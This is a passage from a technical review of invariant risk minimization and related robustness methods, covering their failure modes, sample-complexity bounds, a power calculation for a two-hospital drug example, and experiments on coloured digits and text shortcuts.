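One remedy is a richer test, such as the one in FAIR, the adversarial method for measured variables. FAIR trains a second network to find any pattern in the average residual, so it would detect these cancelling mistakes. V-REx also gives the right answer here. For any fixed predictor, the loss is linear in β, so equal losses in two environments mean equal losses in all of them, and the best predictor with that property is 0.8·X1.

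IRMv1 and V-REx fail in different cases, so *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) adds the two penalties together and adjusts their weights during training. In the drug example, both penalties are zero only for the predictors X1 and 0, and X1 has the lower error. The combination also rules out the bad solution in the two-bit example. On coloured digits, the adaptive weights gave a better solution than an exhaustive search over fixed weights, although the choice among settings used validation data from the test distribution.

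A stricter test of invariance could still select the worse predictor for a new environment. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two invariant predictors, one based on X1 and the other on X2. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09·θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in every training environment, even full IRM chooses the second predictor, which has the higher loss wherever θ is positive.

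### Why sampling noise calls for slack

All the penalties so far assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, the estimated correlations are slightly off in every environment, so an exact invariance condition may have no useful solution.

Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this with three training environments whose values of (α, β) are (0.25, 0.1), (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.3). Scalar IRM finds the right predictor. They then imitate sampling noise by changing the values to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). With these values, exact scalar IRM predicts 0 for every input. As λ grows, IRMv1 gives nearly the same results on the clean and noisy environments, until its predictions on the noisy ones suddenly drop to 0.

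In the drug example, even slight sampling noise can make IRMv1 reject the true cause. With 2,500 patients per hospital, the estimated effect of exposure on severity has a standard error of 0.02. Suppose the estimates are 0.98 at one hospital and 1.02 at the other. Then no multiple of X1 except 0 passes the exact test. The penalty for X1 is only 0.0032, but multiplying it by the λ from the coloured-digit experiment gives 292. Predicting 0 has no penalty and raises the total error only from about 2 to about 4, so it achieves a lower value of the IRMv1 objective than X1 does.

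The remedy is to allow some slack. Kamath and colleagues suggest accepting a final predictor if its error in each environment is within a small ε of the best possible, but they leave open how to do this in practice for full IRM. Ahuja and colleagues prove sample-complexity bounds for a scalar version with slack. Another option is to keep λ moderate and raise it only as the sample grows.

### A predictor that is invariant only on familiar inputs

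A very flexible network can satisfy an invariance penalty on the training data and still behave like the pooled model elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this for the classification model described earlier, in which the spurious features have a different centre in each environment and the label determines the sign of that centre.

Their proof constructs such a predictor. Around each training centre, draw a ball just large enough to contain almost all of that environment's examples. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside them, it uses everything, exactly as pooled training would. If there are d spurious dimensions with variance 1 and the balls have radius √(ε·d), for some ε above 1, the share of training examples outside the balls is at most

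p = exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8)

With d = 500 and ε = 1.5, p is less than two in ten million, so a training set of a million images would usually contain no such example. The squared-slope penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to p². But in a new environment whose centre is far enough from all the training centres, almost every example falls outside the balls. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

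Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and similar penalties. They add that if the training environments nearly covered the possible ones, pooled training should do about as well.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. The predictor has to learn the invariant features, use them on practically all the training data, and then switch abruptly to different behaviour just outside that data. Gradient descent may not tend to produce that switch. The result still rules out any general guarantee based only on a small penalty.

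### Why large networks can drive the penalty to zero

A more ordinary problem is that a large enough network can memorise its training set. If f equals Y for every training example, the averages of f² and f·Y are identical, so the slope is zero in every environment, whatever features the network uses. The errors are also all zero, so the V-REx penalty is zero too.

The penalty is also small when the fit is nearly perfect. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if the total training error is at most δ, the squared slope in each environment is at most 2·L·δ, where L measures how quickly the slope can change. For squared error, the penalty is at most four times the product of the error and the average squared prediction. A network with an average squared prediction of 1 and an error of 0.01 therefore has a penalty of at most 0.04 per environment, even if it relies entirely on spurious features.

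Arjovsky and colleagues had instead suggested that invariance might help when data are scarce and networks large, since ordinary training then tends to favour simple spurious patterns. A very limited model can also fail. They note that if Y = X² and X is centred on zero, the only invariant linear predictor is 0, although X is the sole cause.

Yoshida and Slavakis measured the problem by training ResNet-18, a standard image network, on coloured digits. Over the last 50 passes through the data, the IRMv1 penalty came close to zero, but test accuracy was lower than for two modified versions whose penalty stayed higher. They also cite two 2022 studies, one by Lin and colleagues and one by a different Zhou and colleagues, in which networks satisfied the penalty while still using spurious features. Lin's group responded with a Bayesian version of IRM, and Zhou's group removed connections from the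 network to limit its capacity to fit the data.

The modified versions apply the idea of risk extrapolation to the slopes. Yoshida and Slavakis square the slope for each example before averaging, then add either the variance of this quantity across environments or its worst value over extrapolated environments. They tested both on images, with these accuracies in the test environments:

| Dataset | Pooled | IRMv1 | With variance term | With worst-case term |
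|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 30.9% | 64.7% | 68.1% | 66.8% |
| Coloured clothing | 28.4% | 74.3% | 74.8% | 73.5% |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 76.7% | 75.5% | 75.9% | 72.7% |
| VLCS (photographs from several collections) | 57.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 59.0% |

The variance term improved the average over the four datasets from 68.2% to 69.3%. IRMv1's advantage over pooled training comes almost entirely from the two artificially coloured datasets, where a single feature reverses. On PACS, pooled training was the best of the four methods, although its differences from IRMv1 and the variance version are within the noise.

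Yoshida and Slavakis also tried a linear model with five causal and five anti-causal inputs, where the training environments differed only in the standard deviation of some variables. With standard deviations of 0.2 and 1 in the two environments, the worst-case term reduced the error in the causal weights from 0.80 to 0.22. With 0.2 and 0.6, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.01. The true weights are all 1, so setting every weight to zero would have given an error of 1, which means neither version recovered the causes when the environments were that similar.

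Squaring before averaging makes the penalty nonzero even for the right predictor. In the drug example, the predictor X1 has a penalty of 4 at every hospital, only because severity is noisy, while predicting 0 has no penalty. A large λ would therefore shrink the predictions towards zero even with unlimited data.

### How spurious features fade as the penalty grows

Invariance penalties with similar aims can behave very differently as their strength increases. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain why using Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetism as it heats up. The theory approximates a system's energy when some quantity is close to zero by keeping only the lowest powers of that quantity. Here the quantity is the network's reliance on a spurious feature, and the training objective replaces the energy.

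Their basic model is a miniature two-layer network in which the effective weight on a feature is the product of two trained weights. With squared error, the size of the effective weight after training is

max(0, s − √(μ·(μ + λ2·γ))) / (m + λ4·γ)

Here, s is the strength of the feature's correlation with the target, γ is how much the feature varies between environments, m is its average square, and μ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. λ2 and λ4 are the strengths of penalties that grow with the second and fourth power of the trained weights.

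With s = 0.5, μ = 0.1, and m = γ = 1, the effective weight is 0.4 without an invariance penalty. Raising λ2 to 2.4 brings it to exactly zero. Raising λ4 only shrinks it, to 0.04 at λ4 = 9 and 0.004 at λ4 = 99. A stable feature has a small γ, so a λ2 that eliminates the spurious feature can leave the stable one in place.

Wang and colleagues classify V-REx and IRM as mainly fourth-power penalties, which shrink a spurious feature gradually without removing it. The dose weight in the drug example declines slowly in the same way. IRM also has higher-order terms, which, according to the theory, can make the path reverse direction or drop sharply when the penalty is strong. Penalties that match the average features across environments are second-power penalties and can remove a feature completely.

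Simulations agreed with these predictions, and the broad patterns also held in small nonlinear networks. The penalties began to damage the stable feature at lower strengths with 256 samples per environment than with 8,192. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisier estimates of the differences between environments. Performance in the new environment improved only when the penalty suppressed the spurious feature without damaging the stable one. The theory describes where training settles for a few known features, so it does not predict whether a large network will find the right features.

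### Shortcuts in text

IRM has had mixed results on text. Koh and colleagues (2021) found that it had no consistent advantage over standard training on a broad benchmark that included text. Dranker and colleagues (2021) found little benefit when the environments were natural genres of writing, but more when they built the environments to differ in a known bias.

A more recent test gives IRM much better conditions. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, predicted whether book reviews were helpful, which topic news articles covered, and whether film plots were thrillers or romances. They gave each task a textual shortcut in three ways. In one, the label determined which words they inserted. In another, the inserted words and the label shared a hidden cause. In the last, they selected texts so that an unrelated feature matched the label more often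 than it should. The strength of the shortcut differed between the two training environments, and the test reversed it. Accuracy in the test rose in all nine cases:

| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews, pooled → IRM | News topics, pooled → IRM | Film genres, pooled → IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounder | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
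| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

On new texts from the training environments, IRM was less accurate by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When Grunenwald and colleagues gave the shortcut the same strength in both environments, IRM did no better than pooling. Even a small difference in strength was often enough for IRM to start working, and its test accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

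They also used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. For ten pairs of professions, they resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation in the test data. IRM raised average accuracy from 43% to 79% and improved it for every pair. The average gain was 44 points for the five pairs with the most similar professions and 27 points for the five least similar, mainly because pooled training had such low accuracy on the similar ones. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8% to 47%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

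The benefit was much smaller when the shortcut carried meaning of its own. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. Overall test accuracy was 73.9% with pooled training, 74.5% with a λ of 10 and 70.4% with a λ of 100. The strongest penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews with the misleading actor but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on unaltered reviews.

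In all these experiments, a pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers, and only a linear layer on top of it was trained. In the nine main tests, that layer had at most about 3,000 weights and learned from at least 70,000 texts, so it could not memorise them, which is the main way a large network can satisfy the penalty without learning anything invariant. Freezing a pretrained network and penalising only the last layer is therefore a sensible first attempt for images or text, if the frozen features contain the stable signal in a form a linear layer can use. Grunenwald and colleagues did not test models trained in full, and they warn that IRM may behave differently there.

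## Calculating how many samples are needed

The text experiments with IRM used at least 70,000 training examples each, but a hospital study may have only a few hundred patients. Most sample-complexity theorems leave their constants unspecified or set them for the worst case, so they are a more reliable guide to how the required sample size grows than to the size itself. An analyst who needs a number for a particular dataset can get one from a power calculation.

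In the formulas, n is the number of samples per environment, E is the number of environments and N is the total.

### Bounds for pooled training and IRM

Ahuja and colleagues analyse IRM with a scalar final predictor and some slack. A predictor is acceptable if its squared slope, averaged over the training environments, is at most ε. Among the acceptable predictors, the method picks the one with the lowest training error. The bounds depend on six other quantities:

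- H is the number of candidate predictors.
- δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.
- ν is how far the chosen predictor's error may exceed the lowest achievable error, both measured on the training environments' distribution.
- L is the largest possible loss on one example.
- L′ is the largest possible slope on one example.
- κ is the distance between ε and the nearest true penalty of any candidate.

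For pooled training, a textbook result requires

N > (8L²/ν²) · ln(2H/δ)

With L = 1, ν = 0.1, a million candidates and a 5% failure probability, this comes to about 14,000 samples. A model with two weights has a million candidates if each weight can take 1,000 values.

Under covariate shift, IRM needs the larger of two numbers:

(8L²/ν²) · ln(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

With the same values, L′ = 1 and a slack of 0.1, the two requirements are about 14,600 and 5,900 samples, so IRM needs only 4% more data than pooled training. The difference is small because the best predictor overall is also invariant. Only that predictor has to satisfy the constraint, so the second number does not depend on H. Tightening the slack to ε = 0.01 would still raise the second number to about 590,000, even though the constraint brings no benefit in this case.

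With confounders or anti-causal features, the pooled bound still holds, but it guarantees closeness to the wrong predictor. For IRM with a linear model, Ahuja and colleagues prove that the fitted coefficients are within √ε of the robust solution if

N > (16L′⁴/ε²) · ln(2H/δ)

and the method runs with a slack of ε/2. They later corrected an error in the proof, which left the bound unchanged. With L′ = 1, a million candidates and a 5% failure probability, the numbers are:

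| Slack ε | Total samples N | Guaranteed distance √ε | Highest test error at that distance in the drug example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28,007 | 0.32 | 1.95 |
| 0.01 | 2.8 million | 0.10 | 1.23 |

The last column assumes the least favourable coefficients at that distance from X1. Since pooled training has an error of 3.12, the first row would give a robustness gain of at least 1.17 and the second at least 1.89, out of a possible 2.12. The test error depends heavily on which weight is wrong. Overstating the weight on exposure by 0.1 raises it from 1 to 1.01, while putting a weight of 0.1 on the dose raises it to 1.23.

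The required sample size grows with the inverse fourth power of the guaranteed distance, so halving that distance takes 16 times as much data. The number of candidates matters much less. A model with 20 weights at the same precision has 10⁶⁰ candidates, but at a slack of 0.1 it needs about 227,000 samples, only eight times as many as the model with two weights.

The value of L′ matters most. For squared error, L′ = 1 is correct if predictions and outcomes lie between −0.5 and 0.5. If they lie between −3 and 3, L′ is 36 and the same formula gives 47 billion samples. Shrinking all the variables to lower L′ does not avoid the problem, because it makes it harder to meet the theorem's requirement that the environments differ by a minimum amount.

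The original two hospitals fail the condition whatever units are used, because X2 − X1 also passes IRM's test there. For polynomial relationships, the number of environments needed grows as the number of inputs raised to the polynomial's degree, so a quadratic relationship with ten inputs needs on the order of 100 environments.

Ahuja and colleagues also give a bound that makes no assumption about the cause of the shift. It requires

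N > max(16L′⁴/κ², 8L²/ν²) · ln(4H/δ)

and guarantees only that the chosen predictor satisfies the constraint and has nearly the lowest error among those that do. If the slack is 0.1 and some candidate has a true penalty of 0.101, then κ is at most 0.001 and the bound is at least 291 million samples. That many are necessary to place every candidate on the correct side of the line, even when misplacing a borderline one would do little harm.

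### Faster rates for measured variables

EILLS, the least-squares method with an invariance penalty, has a much better guarantee. Fan and colleagues prove that, with p inputs and under favourable conditions, the distance between its coefficients and the causal ones is at most a constant times

√(p/(nE)) + p/n

The first term is the usual rate for linear regression on all the data when no spurious variables are present. Halving it takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times in the IRM bound. Ahuja and colleagues bound the sampling error for all candidates at once, whereas Fan and colleagues use the fact that the relevant error shrinks as the coefficients approach the true ones.

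With 12 inputs and two environments, the two terms fall from 0.24 and 0.12 at 100 samples per environment to 0.08 and 0.01 at 1,000. Pooled least squares approaches its own limit at the same √(p/(nE)) rate. In the drug example, that limit is 0.72 away from the causal coefficients.

The constant depends on how diverse the environments are, because it is proportional to the penalty strength γ, which must exceed a threshold that rises as the environments become more alike. In a model like the drug example, this threshold grows with the square of the ratio of the two policies' sum to their difference. The ratio is 3 for policies of 1 and 2, and 21 for policies of 1 and 1.1, so the threshold is about 49 times as high in the second case.

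Removing every spurious variable can take far more data than estimating the coefficients well. Suppose the covariance between a spurious variable and the noise in the target is at most c in every environment. Leaving constants aside, EILLS needs n to be well above

(p/c) · (1/(cE) + 1)

to exclude that variable. With 12 inputs and two environments, the expression is 720 for c = 0.1 and 61,200 for c = 0.01. With less data, EILLS may keep the variable, but its coefficients can still be accurate because so weak a variable receives little weight. The guarantee requires n to be only somewhat larger than p.

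When there are more inputs than samples, EILLS with an extra penalty on the number of selected inputs can still find the causal parents. Ignoring constants again, n must be well above s·ln(p)/b², where s is the number of parents and b is the smallest causal coefficient. This expression is about 83 for three parents, a smallest coefficient of 0.5 and 1,000 inputs. Ordinary variable selection without spurious variables needs n to be well above (s + 1/b²)·ln(p), which is about 48 for the same values.

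For nonlinear relationships, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, prove a comparable result for FAIR, which replaces the linear models with neural networks. Up to logarithmic factors, the error falls as

n^(−α/(2α + 1))

where α is the smoothness of the hardest part of the causal relationship divided by the number of inputs to that part. If the hardest part is a twice-differentiable function of one input, α is 2 and halving the error takes 5.7 times as much data. With three inputs, α is 2/3 and it takes 11.3 times as much.

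This is the rate an analyst could achieve if they knew the invariant inputs in advance. It applies once n passes a threshold that depends on how strongly the environments differ. Below the threshold, the bound has an extra term that also depends on the complexity of the spurious relationships. If those relationships are very irregular, small samples can give much worse results than the final rate suggests.

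### The critical sample size

The results for EILLS and FAIR describe particular methods. Zhou and colleagues give a minimax rate, which is the best worst-case error that any method can achieve, even with unlimited computation. In their model, k of the d dimensions of the input are invariant. They measure the squared distance between the estimated and the true invariant subspace, and show that its smallest possible expected value is proportional to

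k(d − k)/(nE)

The numerator is the number of free parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace. A line in a plane needs one, its angle. With 20 features, of which four are invariant, the numerator is 64.

This rate assumes that diversity stays above a fixed minimum, and that the violation of invariance grows in a regular way as the estimate moves away from the true subspace. Zhou and colleagues assume this regularity instead of deriving it. They obtain an explicit role for diversity in the narrower case where each spurious feature is a multiple of the target plus noise. The critical number of samples per environment is then proportional to

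k(d − k)/(E · diversity²)

Below half this number, every method has a worst-case error above some fixed constant, though more data within this range may help on a particular problem. Above twice this number, some method achieves an error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(nE · diversity²), so doubling the sample halves the bound. The theorem does not cover the range in between.

Zhou and colleagues call this change a phase transition, although the theorem doesn't require a sudden jump. The error could also stay roughly level and then decline gradually. The constant in the critical size is unspecified, so researchers can use the formula to compare two designs but not to determine whether 500 patients are enough.

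The drug example fits this model, with one invariant feature and one spurious one. Its diversity is the difference between the two prescribing policies. Reducing that difference from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the critical size by 100.

With more spurious features, the theorem requires the environments to differ substantially in every spurious direction. The 20-feature simulations would need 17 environments to meet this requirement but had only four. At least one spurious direction therefore does not vary at all, and the theorem gives no finite critical size. So although the simulations can show a similar pattern, they do not test the theorem.

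The table compares these bounds, omitting constants for EILLS, FAIR and the two results of Zhou and colleagues. Its last row gives the requirement for pooled training, which Zheng (2026) derives in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*

| Method | Source | What the result describes | Bound or rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Ahuja and colleagues | Total samples for an error within ν of the pooled optimum | (8L²/ν²) · ln(2H/δ) |
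| IRM, covariate shift | Ahuja and colleagues | Total samples for the same accuracy | Larger of (8L²/ν²) · ln(4H/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · ln(2/δ) |
| IRM, confounders or anti-causal features | Ahuja and colleagues | Total samples for coefficients within √ε of the robust ones | (16L′⁴/ε²) · ln(2H/δ) |
| EILLS | Fan and colleagues | Distance from the causal coefficients | √(p/(nE)) + p/n |
| FAIR | Gu and colleagues | Distance from the causal function, for large enough n | n^(−α/(2α + 1)) |
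| Best possible method | Zhou and colleagues | Squared distance from the invariant subspace | k(d − k)/(nE) |
| Best possible method | Zhou and colleagues | Critical samples per environment | k(d − k)/(E · diversity²) |
| Pooled training | Zheng | Samples per environment for a low relative training error | A/E + B, where A and B depend on the target accuracy |

### A power calculation for the two hospitals

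In the drug example, all the variances are known, so an ordinary power calculation gives actual numbers. Suppose the analyst regresses severity on exposure and dose in each hospital and tests whether the coefficient of exposure is the same in both. With unlimited data, that coefficient is 1/(1 + a²), or 0.5 for a = 1 and 0.2 for a = 2. With n patients, its sampling variance is V/n, where

V = (2a² + 1)/(1 + a²)²

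This gives V = 0.75 for the first hospital and 0.36 for the second. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of patients per hospital is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (V1 + V2)/(difference in coefficients)²

The first factor is 7.85, so n = 7.85 · 1.11/0.09, or about 97. If the second hospital had a = 1.1, its coefficient would be 0.4525 and its V would be 0.70. The difference would be only 0.0475, and n would rise to about 5,040. For a = 1.01, n would be about 474,000.

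Other comparisons need different numbers of patients:

| What the test compares between hospitals | Patients per hospital, a = 1 and 2 | Patients per hospital, a = 1 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of exposure, with the dose in the model | 97 | 5,040 |
| Both coefficients of that model together | 36 | 3,700 |
| Coefficient of the dose, used alone | 39 | 5,640 |
| Coefficient of severity in a regression of dose on severity | 8 | 785 |

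The test in the last row is the most efficient because its coefficient is the prescribing policy. Using this test requires knowing that staff set the dose in response to severity. Someone who knows that could leave out the dose without any test, but the comparison can still show whether the policies differ enough for an invariance method to detect the difference.

Zhou and colleagues' formula predicts a 100-fold increase in the required sample when the difference in policy falls from 1 to 0.1. The increase in the table ranges from 52-fold for the exposure coefficient to 144-fold for the dose alone, so the formula gives the right order of magnitude here.

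Testing several relationships requires more samples. With a standard correction for ten tests, each at the 0.5% level, the required number rises from 97 patients to 164 in the first case and from 5,040 to about 8,550 in the second.

Estimating the invariant predictor requires far fewer samples than establishing that the dose is unstable. Once the analyst has excluded the dose, regressing severity on exposure with 97 patients from each hospital gives an expected test error only about 0.005 above the minimum of 1.

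This calculation gives a rough curve for the robustness gain. Suppose an analyst who suspects the dose tests the exposure coefficient, predicts from exposure alone if the test finds a difference, and otherwise keeps the pooled model. Ignoring the small sampling error in the final coefficients, the expected gain is the power of the test multiplied by the gain from excluding the dose:

| Patients per hospital | Expected gain at a = −1, training on a = 1 and 2 | Expected gain at a = −1, training on a = 1 and 1.1 |
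|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.72 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 2.12 | 2.02 |
| Unlimited | 2.12 | 2.54 |

With enough patients, the similar hospitals offer the larger gain, because pooled training relies more heavily on the dose when its correlation with severity barely changes between hospitals. But with 1,000 patients per hospital, the expected gain is less than a quarter of that. With the more different hospitals, 100 patients each are enough for about four fifths of the gain.

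### More environments or more samples in each

The minimax rate of Zhou and colleagues depends only on the total number of samples, so at a given diversity, ten environments of 100 samples give the same rate as two of 500. The EILLS bound is lower when the same total is split among fewer, larger environments. Suppose an analyst with 12 inputs divides 10,000 samples equally among the environments. The first term of the bound is 0.035 for any number of environments. The second is 0.002 with two environments, 0.024 with 20 and 0.24 with 200.

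The second term depends on n alone because the EILLS penalty squares the correlation between the residual and each selected input in every environment. The squares of random errors are never negative, so they don't cancel when averaged across environments, and a bias of order 1/n remains in the penalty however many environments are added.

New environments can still help more than new samples if they add diversity. In the power calculation, 97 patients from a second hospital with a = 2 are as informative as 5,040 from one with a = 1.1, provided the first hospital has as many patients as the second in each case.

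Zheng's bound also combines a term that falls with the number of environments and one that does not:

n ≥ χ/(2·e²·E) + κ·D/(e·m)

Here e is the target for the pooled classifier's relative training error, which is its training error minus that of each environment's own ideal classifier, averaged over environments. D is again the VC dimension of the model class, and m measures how clearly the inputs determine the labels. κ is a logarithmic factor, and χ depends on the largest possible loss and the failure probability. With Zheng's illustrative values and e = 0.1, the formula requires about 921/E + 50 samples per environment.

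| Environments | Zheng's criterion, samples per environment | Samples per environment that bring the underlying bound down to 0.1 | Total for the underlying bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 971 | 1,019 | 1,019 |
| 10 | 142 | 178 | about 1,780 |
| 100 | 59 | 77 | about 7,660 |

Zheng drops a positive term while simplifying, so the criterion is lower than the underlying bound requires. With ten environments of 142 samples each, the underlying bound is 0.116, which is above the target of 0.1.

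A more serious problem is that the proof reverses an inequality. Classifiers fitted separately to each environment fit their own training data at least as well as the pooled classifier does, but the proof assumes that the pooled classifier's average training error is no higher than theirs. The bound can therefore fail when the ideal classifiers differ. Suppose two people rate the same sentences by exactly opposite standards. A separate classifier for each rater could be perfect. Any single classifier that uses only the sentence has an average error of 50%, yet the bound approaches zero as the number of ratings grows.

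If all the environments share one ideal classifier and the model class contains it, the pooled classifier's training error cannot exceed the ideal classifier's, because pooled training minimises this error. The relative training error is then at most zero for any sample size, so the requirement of 50 samples per environment comes from the proof, not the task. Zheng's separate bound for new environments adds a term for how much they differ from the training environments, and collecting more samples from the same training environments does not reduce that term.

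## How the robustness gain changes with sample size in experiments

In experiments, more training data sometimes increases the robustness gain, sometimes reduces it and sometimes makes no lasting difference. On one set of coloured digits, IRM's advantage over pooled training grew from 1 percentage point with 1,000 images to 39 points with 60,000. On another, it fell from 3 points with 500 images to 1 point with 2,000. These results are compatible because, with unlimited data, pooled training would still use colour on the first dataset but probably not on the second.

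### Four ways to colour the digits

Ahuja and colleagues made four datasets from the MNIST digits. The task is always to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The standard training images supply two training environments of equal size, and the standard test images supply the test environment. The datasets differ in where the colour comes from:

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Rule for the colour |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal (the original coloured digits) | 25% | The colour copies the label, including any mistake in it |
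| Confounded | 25% | The colour marks whether the label is wrong |
| Hybrid | 25% | 80% of images follow the anti-causal rule, the rest the confounded one |
| Covariate shift | None | The colour is random, but most of the images kept are those whose colour matches the label |

The rule fails for 10% of images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

In the confounded version, colour alone gives no information about the label. A network that sees both shape and colour can still use colour by reversing the label predicted from shape whenever the colour indicates that this prediction is wrong. This strategy is right for 85% of the training images and wrong for 90% of the test images. Under covariate shift, shape determines the label, so colour adds no information.

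Ahuja and colleagues trained both methods on samples of different sizes, with ten runs for each size. The table gives the average percentage of errors in the test environment, with pooled training first and IRM second:

| Training images | Anti-causal | Confounded | Hybrid | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.0 / 77.1 | 65.2 / 65.6 | 65.4 / 67.0 | 47.3 / 42.8 |
| 5,000 | 75.2 / 74.9 | 67.9 / 67.6 | 62.9 / 61.1 | 23.9 / 28.9 |
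| 10,000 | 74.7 / 60.4 | 66.9 / 59.3 | 62.1 / 51.5 | 15.8 / 14.8 |
| 30,000 | 69.9 / 49.6 | 67.3 / 47.0 | 60.5 / 35.0 | 9.9 / 11.2 |
| 60,000 | 72.0 / 32.8 | 67.6 / 44.9 | 59.7 / 32.8 | 8.2 / 9.6 |

In the first three datasets, IRM and pooled training do about equally badly with up to 5,000 images. With more images, IRM does better, while even a sixtyfold increase in data barely changes the error of pooled training. A model that used only the shape would be wrong 25% of the time. With 60,000 images, IRM's error is within 8 percentage points of that in the anti-causal and hybrid versions. In the confounded version, its error is still 45%, little better than guessing, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest that overcoming confounding may take more samples.

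Under covariate shift, more data from the same environments is enough to fix pooled training, whose error falls from 47% to 8%. IRM leads by 4.4 points at 1,000 images, well outside the sampling error, but trails by 1.5 points at 60,000. Its 5-point deficit at 5,000 images means little because the standard error is about as large.

### Training length changed along with sample size

Different training schedules complicate the interpretation of the growing gain in the first three datasets. IRM always trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 512 images, whereas pooled training made 100 passes through the data. IRM therefore saw each image about 500 times with 1,000 images, but only about nine times with 60,000. Pooled training took roughly 200 steps at the smallest size and 11,700 at the largest, although Ahuja and colleagues give 118,000 for the largest, which does not fit their batch size. They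 chose 100 passes to make sure pooled training converged, because it learned more slowly at the same learning rate.

Repeated passes matter because a quarter of the labels are wrong. The network has over 150,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone, so it could easily memorise 1,000 images, which would bring the IRM penalty to zero whatever features it used. It had much less opportunity to memorise 60,000 images in nine passes. Some of IRM's improvement may therefore come from making fewer passes through the data. The 100 passes of pooled training may also have led the network to memorise many wrong labels in the large samples.

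Training length can make a large difference. In a coloured-digit run by Zhou and colleagues, IRM's accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 71% after five passes through the same data to 84% after 29. To separate the effects of training length and sample size in the study by Ahuja and colleagues, someone would have to repeat it with the same number of passes at every sample size, or choose the stopping point separately for each method and size. Until then, the table is good evidence that IRM can do much better with 60,000 images than with 1,000, but weaker evidence about how much of the improvement comes from the additional images.

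IRM's low error at 60,000 images also shows that the two training environments contain enough information to learn mainly from shape, at least for this network and training procedure. A lack of such information in the environments therefore doesn't explain why IRM fails at 1,000 images.

### Regression with 50 to 2,000 samples

Ahuja and colleagues also ran linear regressions on simulated data, where training length is less of a concern. Pooled training used ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution, and IRM took 50,000 steps on the full dataset at every sample size. Five of the ten inputs were causes of the target. The random variation in the causes and the target had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one training environment and 2 in the other.

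In the anti-causal version, the other five inputs were effects of the target. In the confounded version, a hidden variable influenced the causes, the target and the other inputs. The hybrid combined the two, and under covariate shift the other inputs were unrelated to the target. The table gives the squared distance between the estimated coefficients and the causal ones, averaged over 25 runs, again with pooled training first:

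| Samples | Anti-causal | Confounded | Hybrid | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.57 / 0.82 | 1.48 / 0.59 | 1.81 / 1.13 | 0.65 / 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.90 / 0.63 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.18 / 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.08 / 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.037 / 0.051 |
| 1,500 | 0.79 / 0.53 | 0.07 / 0.10 | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.021 / 0.045 |
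| 2,000 | 0.77 / 0.54 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.018 / 0.035 |

This distance indicates the robustness gain only indirectly, because it does not measure the error in a new environment. Still, IRM's advantage is largest with 50 samples in all four versions, the reverse of the pattern for images. With more samples, the advantage settles at about 0.2 in the anti-causal and hybrid versions and disappears in the confounded one.

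Ahuja and colleagues explain that IRM's advantage disappears because, with unlimited data, pooled training has very little bias in their confounded setup. The gap of 0.89 at 50 samples must therefore come almost entirely from random variation in the least-squares estimates, and IRM's estimates evidently varied less. A penalty that restricts the coefficients can reduce variation even when there is hardly any spurious correlation to remove. If that happened here, we can infer little about invariance from the advantage at 50 samples. A fairer comparison would also have included pooled regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients.

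IRM has its own lasting bias in the anti-causal version, where its distance stays near 0.54 regardless of sample size. Two environments may be too few, since the sufficient condition of Arjovsky and colleagues requires at least 20 for ten inputs and a single learned feature.

Under covariate shift, IRM's distance at 2,000 samples is about twice that of pooled training. The absolute difference is tiny but larger than sampling error alone would suggest, so using the penalty where it was not needed slightly increased the distance.

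### Digits on which the gain shrinks

Zhou and colleagues trained on coloured digits whose two training environments differed much more. The rates at which colour and label disagreed were 40 percentage points apart, compared with 10 in the study by Ahuja and colleagues. The accuracies in the test environment, from two of their tables, were:

| Training images | Pooled | IRM | IRM's lead | Grey digits only |
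|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 3.0 points | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 88.5% | 90.0% | 1.5 points | not given |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 1.0 point | 93.0% |

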